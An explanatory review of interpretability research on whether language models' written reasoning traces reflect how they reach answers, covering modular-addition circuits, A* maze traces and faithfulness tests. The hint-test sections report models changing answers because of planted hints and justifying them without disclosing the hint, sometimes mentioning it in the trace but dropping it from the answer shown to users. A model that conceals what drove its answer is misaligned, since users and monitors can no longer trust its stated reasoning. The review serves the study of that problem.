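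Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four tasks and five language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains the scoring. In one track, a method ranks the parts of a model by importance. Its score reflects how much of its behaviour the model keeps when reduced to a circuit of only the top-ranked parts, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In the other track, a method predicts where the hidden states store a given variable, and it scores well if changing the variable there changes the model's behaviour as expected.

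In the second track, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best. The features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find meaningful variables, did no better than the individual numbers in the hidden state.

Some entrants in the later competition improved substantially on earlier results by using non-linear functions. This may be real progress, but Sutter and colleagues found with untrained networks that a flexible map can create the variable it is supposed to find. A planted circuit could help tell the two cases apart, but only in a much simpler network.

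### Addition on a circle

Another way to get a known answer is to study one trained network until no important part of its procedure is in doubt. Researchers have come closest to this with networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*. On a clock face, where *n* is 12, 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with *n* = 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it also get the other pairs right. They concluded that it had learned the following procedure:

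1. Represent *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and *b* in the same way, where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. Combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for sin(w(a + b)).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when *c* is correct.
4. Repeat this for several values of *k*, add up the scores, and choose the highest.

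The repetition matters because a single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.998. The network mainly used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had unusually good evidence. Step 2 explained more than 90% of the variance in the hidden values that should have matched it. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's final scores with ones calculated from the formula also improved its predictions. The researchers described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered.

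### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found a similar network that used a different procedure. They called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The clock requires the network to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, which always gave the two numbers equal weight. It still learned to add and arranged the numbers in circles.

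The network's procedure is called the pizza. It averages the two points to get their midpoint, inside the circle, instead of adding the two angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the line that runs from 12:30 through the centre to 6:30. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies on the same line, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

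The weakness of this method is that numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. For a single circle, the two procedures give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor doesn't depend on *c*, so both formulas give the same answer unless that factor is zero. It only makes the pizza network less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. The pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

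Zhong and colleagues compared the two formulas with the constant-attention network's scores for every possible answer to every sum, keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit to a noisy network, but the pizza formula's closer fit showed that the clock was the wrong description.

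When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they found sharp transitions between the two procedures. Some networks ran several copies of the pizza procedure in parallel, and a few used non-circular arrangements.

### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only one number below 91, 10, is on both lists.

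This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 59, which has no factors except 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. For each frequency, a neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each group contains the correct answer and many wrong ones, but the wrong ones differ between frequencies, so combining a few groups gives the correct answer the highest score.

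They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further out. One programmer might write it with a linked list and another with a queue, but both programs do the same search. By this comparison, the clock and the pizza could both accurately describe how particular networks implement the abstract algorithm. Calling them the same algorithm would then describe the networks more abstractly, but it wouldn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong.

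The lower level still matters for some predictions. With only one circle left, the pizza network gets every sum wrong when the two numbers are certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy does not depend on that distance. The abstract algorithm does not predict this difference.

The abstract algorithm may also fit too easily, since it covers almost any network whose neurons respond in waves. But McCracken and colleagues used it to predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and they found this pattern over a wide range of *n*. With *n* = 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

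*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, conflicts with the earlier account. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the values entering the neurons after attention, one frequency at a time. If the clock network had already added the angles, these values should form a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as the pizza procedure predicts. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

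If they are right, the original account of how these networks combine *a* and *b* was wrong, not just too detailed. However, the shared shape is observational evidence, and later parts of the two networks could use the same disc differently. The shape alone also doesn't explain a difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the score for the correct answer depends only on the distance between *a* and *b*, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85.

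The evidence for the circles has held up through these revisions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found them. Researchers therefore have better evidence for how these networks represent numbers than for how the networks combine those numbers, even though the networks are small enough to test on every possible input.

### Traces of a search algorithm

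None of these networks writes out its working. Kambhampati's group trained networks that do, using an algorithm whose steps a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and records, for each one, the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the number still to go. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest total, which "closes" that cell, and adds its free neighbours to the list. It stops when it closes the goal.

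Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 cells by 30. Every example contained the maze, a complete trace of A\* solving it, and the path. On new mazes, the network generated a trace and then a path. A checker replayed the trace and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that wasn't on the open list.

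On mazes like those it was trained on, the network found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct answers had a valid trace. A network trained on more open, cave-like mazes found a path in 56.2% of them, and 81.1% of those paths had a valid trace. The researchers conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct solution.

They also trained a network on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes with traces of that length, it found 67.8% of the paths, and 87.9% of those correct answers had valid traces. On harder mazes, which take A\* 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found only 16.2% of the paths, and just over half of those correct answers had valid traces.

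The checker counts a trace as invalid if it contains even one error. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens contains 850 operations. If each operation had a 1 in 1,300 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 52% of such traces would be valid. The low figure on hard mazes is therefore compatible with a network that gets nearly every operation right. But its error rate per operation would still have to be more than twice as high as on mazes of familiar length, where a rate of about 1 in 3,500 would explain the result.

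Valmeekam and colleagues did not test whether traces or paths were optimal, and the errors they describe do not include choosing the wrong cell from the list to close. A trace that the checker accepts as valid is a legal search of the maze, but it could apparently explore the cells in a different order from A\*.

Across all five types of test maze, 8.2% of the first network's responses contained a different kind of error, in which the trace followed the rules but the path didn't match it. In those cases, the network did not simply take its answer from the trace.

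### Traces from the wrong maze

In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training examples, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a search through some other maze. Networks trained this way never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, but they still found the correct path in 83.3% of mazes of the first type, slightly more than the network trained on correct traces. A network trained on paths alone found it in 10.0%.

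On the cave-like mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. Further training with reinforcement learning also brought the network trained on correct traces to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The swapped-trace network writes steps that open and close cells in the style of A\*, but they describe the wrong maze, so the network must get the information it needs for the path in some other way. A trace can therefore look like an algorithm, and training on such traces can greatly improve a network's answers, even when the written steps are not the ones that solve the problem.

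The network trained on *correct* traces may still use what its steps mean, even though the other network does not. The two were trained differently and could have learned different methods, just as constant attention led to a different way of adding. A researcher could test this by altering a cell partway through a correct trace and checking whether the path changes to match. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude only that traces can, but don't have to, have a meaning that people can interpret.

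### From small models to large ones

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written as English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small networks. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on the type of maze used in training and on one with longer corridors.

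| Traces in training | Small network, same type | Small network, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, same type | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The results for Qwen3-8B support the opposite conclusion. Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces, while correct traces raised accuracy on the long corridors by 21 percentage points. All of its correct answers on these two types of maze came with valid traces. The researchers base their claim of consistency mainly on a comparison with a version of Qwen3-8B that had not been trained on mazes, which found 1.3% of the paths. That comparison does not separate the effect of the traces from the effect of practising on 50,000 mazes.

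On cave-like mazes carved by a random walk, however, correct traces did worse than no traces (53.4% against 61.5%). Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before. Even so, the content of the traces mattered more for Qwen3-8B than for the small networks.

The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest models. The small maze networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and learned only to solve mazes, whereas a large model is trained on many arguments in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The maze experiments show that a trace can look like a search and improve the answer even though the search in the trace did not produce the answer. Researchers can learn how often this happens in large models only by testing those models.

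## Tests of whether stated reasoning is faithful

A program could check the A\* traces because A\* has fixed rules. Most questions people ask a large model have no such rules, so researchers alter the trace or the question and see whether the answer changes. They call a trace faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful in several ways, and most tests detect only one of them.

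The answer may not depend on the trace at all. The trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question. Or the answer may depend on the trace but not on what its words mean, for example because extra tokens of any kind let the network do more computation.

Some of these failures undermine a reconstruction built from the trace more than others. A proof that Rex is a C, with "Rex is a B" as a step, implies that this line helped produce the answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the line, the proof describes only the text. If the line matters for some reason other than its meaning, the proof explains its effect incorrectly, because the proof relies only on the line's meaning. An omission, such as an unmentioned hint that influenced the answer, is less serious. The written steps may still have worked as the proof describes, in which case the proof lacks a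 premise.

### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised several tests that researchers still use. In one, called truncation, they cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If that answer matched its answer after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences had not changed it.

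*LIFT* (2025) uses a version based on probabilities. If q is the question, a the answer and r₁, …, r_n the sentences of the trace, the score for sentence i is

log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_{i−1})

Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 90% after the full trace. If it gives the answer 30% after only the first two sentences, the score for the third sentence is log 3, or about 1.1. If it already gives the answer 88% at that point, the score is about 0.02. The score measures the effect of the third sentence together with everything after it.

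Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. In a 175-billion-parameter model, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models depended less on the trace on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more without it. The gain in accuracy from the trace was a poor guide to how much answers depended on it. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

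Today's reasoning models write much longer traces, and a good deal of the text comes after the answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* forced an answer after every sentence of the trace and found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. These figures include tasks that only required choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the answers never changed.

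If a model gives the same answer without the later text, it evidently didn't need that text to reach the answer. The later text may still have been a check on a tentative answer, which the model would have dropped if the check had failed.

### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, found that 6% was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer depended on the altered sentence.

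An answer that stays the same when the stated reasoning is changed is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that an assertion is irrelevant to the conclusion if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. They also describe cases where a model makes an error in its written steps and later corrects it without saying so. For example, a model may give the long side of a triangle as 16 and later add up the sides using the correct value, 13. They conclude that the answer came from computation outside the written steps.

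This is persuasive for silent corrections, since anyone who followed the steps literally would get a different answer. But the criterion is too strict for planted errors, because a model that relies on its steps may also detect and correct a bad one.

### When the test changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, tested whether language models react to tampering in this way. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, its trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a digit so that the middle step read "611 + 30 =" and checked whether the model next wrote 641.

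On average across the tested steps, the model followed the change to its written working 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy a finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. Taken at face value, this means the model often did not use that working.

Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after the error and read 60 of the continuations. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For example, after the researchers changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 to get back to 427.

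They suspected that the tampering itself made the model stop relying on the altered step. To test this on the second addition, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other problems with untouched traces, then forced it to use those patterns on the altered traces. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. When they imposed patterns from other altered traces, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention was not enough by itself to produce the increase.

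The model therefore seems to use the written number at this step in ordinary runs, but to rely on other information when the number is wrong. An ordinary tampering test would have greatly understated how much the model depends on the trace. Makelov and colleagues described the opposite case, an illusion in which an intervention creates an effect that the network doesn't normally have.

Fixing attention is also unnatural and may prevent a check that the model otherwise does in every run. The task was easy, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat an unchanged answer as proof that a step did not contribute to it.

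### Letting the model write a different step

In resampling, the model writes the replacement sentence itself, so researchers don't have to insert one from another source. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model continue a reasoning trace 100 times from just before a sentence S and 100 times with S in place. They then compared the two sets of final answers, using only those replacements that differed in meaning from S.

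One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose a trace is leading toward 20 when the model writes "Let me check this by converting to decimal". The model then calculates that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits.

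Say that the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the sentence about checking, and in 30% of runs with a different sentence in its place. Otherwise it answers 20. The importance of the sentence is the divergence between these distributions:

0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.5 bits

The conversion to decimal would score much lower, because once the model has decided to convert the number, it will do so in nearly every run, whatever words it uses. Forced answers give the opposite ranking, because the answer changes from 20 to 19 only when the model completes the calculation.

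Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effect under resampling. A formal proof of the solution would include the calculations but leave out "Let me check this". The proof could therefore be an accurate record of how the model got its result and still omit the sentence that determined which result it got.

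The study covers 20 traces from one main model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. As a cross-check, the researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

An idea that the researcher removed can also return when the trace is resampled. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times a researcher must intervene to keep an idea from returning, and measures the effect of its absence from the whole trace. Without this precaution, an idea that the model always returns to would look unimportant.

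*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, used continuations to track a model's chance of success through a trace. In 20% of the correct traces that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote for hard competition problems, the chance stayed near zero until it jumped at the very end. When the researchers read traces of this kind, they found that the models were mostly guessing, and in some places the models wrote that they were. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, produced no such traces on the same problems.

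### Steps with little effect

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores individual reasoning steps by combining two tests. Both slightly change the numbers in a step, and the model is then prompted to answer immediately. One test leaves the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needs this step. The other also disturbs the earlier steps, to see whether this step can lead to the answer without their support. The score is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer.

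Suppose that disturbing a step lowers this probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 10% when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26. The first test alone would have shown almost no effect, because the earlier steps already supported the answer.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less decorative. On mathematics problems, these steps made up nearly 30% of the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% of those of Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those of Qwen3.6-35B. Most were intermediate calculations, and some were apparent checks of earlier work.

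The word "decorative" overstates the result, because the score depends on answers the model is forced to give partway through its reasoning. A model that has to answer after the fifth step of a forty-step solution probably won't know the answer, whether that step is right or wrong. The step will then score close to zero even if all the later ones build on it. This may be one reason later steps tended to score higher.

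Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, and the model kept most of its accuracy. It could mostly do without those steps once the rest of the trace existed, but it may have needed them to write the rest.

Retraining gives better evidence. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still solved 88% of the problems but used 488 tokens on average instead of 732. A model can learn to do without about a third of the text, although this doesn't show that the original model didn't use it.

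Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that affects whether a model uses a step. In cases where a Qwen-2.5 model had ignored a planted error in a mathematics problem, adding this direction at the most effective layer made the model give a wrong answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a random direction. It also increased the model's attention to the step, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that whether a model uses a written step depends on where its attention goes.

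Nikankin and colleagues, whose probes could predict a step's importance from hidden states, studied only problems that the models could rarely solve without a reasoning trace. They deleted as many steps as they could without losing the answer. When they used the network's internal signals to choose the order of deletion, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 22% to 33% when the order was random.

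Random deletion gave similar results, which suggests that a trace often contains several small sets of steps, each enough to produce the answer. If two steps supply the same fact, whichever one the researcher deletes first will look removable. Which steps get labeled "important" therefore depends partly on the order of deletion, and the test doesn't identify a single set of steps that the model relied on.

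*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a model's internal features to examine whether its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. It compares the features active when the model answers directly with those active when it writes a trace. Switching off the features common to both had a similarly large effect in either case, while the features active only with a trace added essentially nothing. The model may therefore reach its answer in much the same way whether or not it writes the steps. But the common features might instead represent the subject of the question, which any method of answering would need.

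### Hints that the trace leaves out

These tests all alter the trace, so they can't reveal an influence that is missing from it. To find one, researchers plant an influence in the question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified their wrong answers in the traces without mentioning the pattern.

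Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this into a standard test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

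*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, using six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints about the user's own opinion only 53.9% of the time.

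The rates depend heavily on the method used to judge whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two studies may therefore report different rates because they used different judging methods rather than because their models differ.

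A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. An answer may also omit the hint because it is a summary and leaves out most of the trace. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will miss many acknowledgements that appear in the trace.

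In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. They suggest that training with rule-based rewards encourages faithful traces. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful. A reward for correct answers doesn't directly penalise a model for leaving out a cue, so any gain in faithfulness would be a side effect.

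*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to Barez and colleagues, argues that a trace can omit a hint and still describe steps that the answer depends on. The paper replaces each trace that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, it counts the trace as faithful by this measure.

A hint might lead a model to consider option C, write an argument for C, and rely on that argument for its answer. Without the argument, the model might return to its original answer, B. The trace then omits the hint but includes the argument that produced the answer, so calling it simply faithful or unfaithful would be misleading.

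Acknowledging the hint also doesn't show that the rest of a trace is faithful. A model that routinely restates everything in the question would score 100% on the hint test, even if its traces were wrong about everything else that led to its answers. Conversely, a trace can be right not to credit the hint, because a model that was undecided between B and the hinted answer, C, may move to C by chance.

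### Whether the meaning does the work

Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning traces with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy on any task, so the traces' benefit didn't come from just giving the network more tokens to compute with. They also had another model reword the traces, and performance stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the choice of words either.

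In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), however, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that dots can sometimes replace a readable trace. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. The finding about dots is compatible with the earlier result, since a network may be able to use dots in one setting even if language models generally don't. Unlike written steps, dots can't carry an intermediate result back to an early layer.

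Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a trace can be essential without being an explanation. They ask you to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You might do several calculations in your head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand.

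Only the text carries information from one run of a language model's network to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the text as the state of a computation. It has to contain what the next step needs, but it doesn't have to show how the network produced it.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from all those before it:

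42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

Another program could multiply 14 by 18/6, using a rule that gives the right multiplier at each step. Both programs write the same numbers and need their earlier output to continue, but the numbers don't show which rule produced them. A program might also calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

The other part of the argument is that a model may not read its text as we do. A program could add 10 to each result before writing it and subtract 10 from each number before using it, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The sequence would look wrong to an outside reader, but the program would work correctly.

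This shows that private meanings are possible, and planted errors can test for them. If a program has a hidden step that subtracts 10, changing one of its numbers will produce results that look wrong to anyone who reads the numbers normally. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the model wrote 6%, which is correct if the numbers have their ordinary meaning. GPT-OSS-20B also uses digits as a person would when it continues "611 + 30 =" with 641. Results that follow from the ordinary meaning of an edit are the best evidence that the model uses that meaning.

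Levy and colleagues state that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the evidence they cite shows only that traces are sometimes incomplete or misleading. The swapped A\* traces show that small networks can learn to benefit from steps with the wrong content. But there is reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to use words in their ordinary sense, because they have that sense in its training text.

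Bachmann and colleagues also found that a weaker model could solve problems it had previously failed when given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. Qwen3-0.6B improved markedly with partial traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different company. A code private to one model wouldn't help another, so at least some of the useful content must be shared.

They illustrate the kind of content that might transfer with the identity

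n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Anyone who knows that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is the square of n² + 3n + 1 can find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 by setting n to 28, which gives 869. A person can use this hint for the same reason a model can. Transfer between models doesn't prove that they share our reading of every sentence, since networks trained on similar text might share associations that people don't notice.

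### The dispute over reading traces

Kambhampati thinks reasoning traces mislead people because they resemble reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that, given how language models learn, accurately describing the steps to a solution should be harder for them than guessing the solution. In his view, a trace makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling related words can jog your memory, but it needn't describe anything that happened. In a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, his group asks researchers to stop treating these tokens as thoughts.

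This view fits the transfer results, because another model's partial solution would also make the right answer easier to retrieve. It fits less well with the results on planted errors, because those errors lead the model to specific wrong answers. Kambhampati could reply that a model retrieves "641" after "611 + 30 =" because it has seen many sums. But if the model retrieves each small result from the one before, it is still carrying out the calculation written in the trace.

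METR argues that traces can be highly informative despite their omissions. Young similarly distinguishes a trace that mirrors the computation from one that only correlates with behaviour relevant to safety. A monitor looking for signs of sabotage needs only the correlation. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that the trace probably matters more on harder tasks, where a model needs its intermediate results.

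Barez and colleagues are closer to this position than their paper's title suggests. They require an explanation to disclose the relevant causes, but not to match the internal computation one to one, and they accept that traces are useful for communication. They mainly object to relying on a trace without further checks, especially in medicine and law. A formal reconstruction needs at least as much checking, because it makes claims about individual steps, which a monitor doesn't need to make.

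Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that an Apple study, in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, reflected a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The study tested whether models could solve the puzzles, so even if he is right, the newer models' traces could still be unfaithful.

His objection applies more directly to Lanham's and Turpin's results, which come from models that predate today's reasoning models. Young, Kang and Zhao tested newer models and still found omissions, answers that sometimes depended on the stated reasoning and sometimes were only justified by it, and many steps with little measurable effect. They tested only open models, and the strongest closed models may differ.

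Outside researchers can't easily test whether a commercial model's stated reasoning is faithful. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. When OpenAI's model solved a famous geometry problem in 2026, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, although Bubeck said that it had released the chain of thought. Readers can use the summary to follow the proof, but researchers would need the original trace to cut, edit or resample it.

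### Testing Rex's trace

A capable model will answer "yes" to the question about Rex without writing anything, so truncating the trace won't change its answer. This result shows that the model doesn't need its written steps, but it may have guessed, completed a familiar pattern or run both deductions internally.

The tests are more useful on a longer problem. Suppose that Rex is an A₁, every A₁ is an A₂, and so on up to A₅₁, with the fifty rules in a random order. The problem also contains a similar series about Ds, which ends with the rule that no D₅₁ is an A₅₁. If the model can't answer reliably without a trace, truncating the trace should show that the answer depends strongly on it.

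Now the researcher changes "Rex is an A₂₀" to "Rex is a D₂₀". If the model continues with D₂₁ and D₂₂ and answers "no", the answer depends on the written step and on its meaning. Extra tokens alone would not make the model switch to the D series, and a habit of answering "yes" to such problems would not produce a "no". If the model returns to the A series, it may have ignored the sentence or corrected it. Fixing the model's attention, as Kang and colleagues did, could help distinguish these cases.

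To test for omissions, the researcher reverses one rule so that nothing follows about Rex and A₅₁, and adds to the question that the user thinks the answer is "yes". Suppose the model misquotes the reversed rule, completes the series and agrees with the user. A program that checks only whether each step follows from the premises stated in the trace will accept the proof. Comparing those premises with the question reveals the misquoted rule, but the researcher has to ask the question again without the hint to find out whether the hint was responsible.

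Even if the trace passes every test, the network may not have made its deductions one line at a time. It could have worked several rules ahead in its hidden states and then written out the skipped steps. The researcher would have to intervene on the hidden states between lines to find out.
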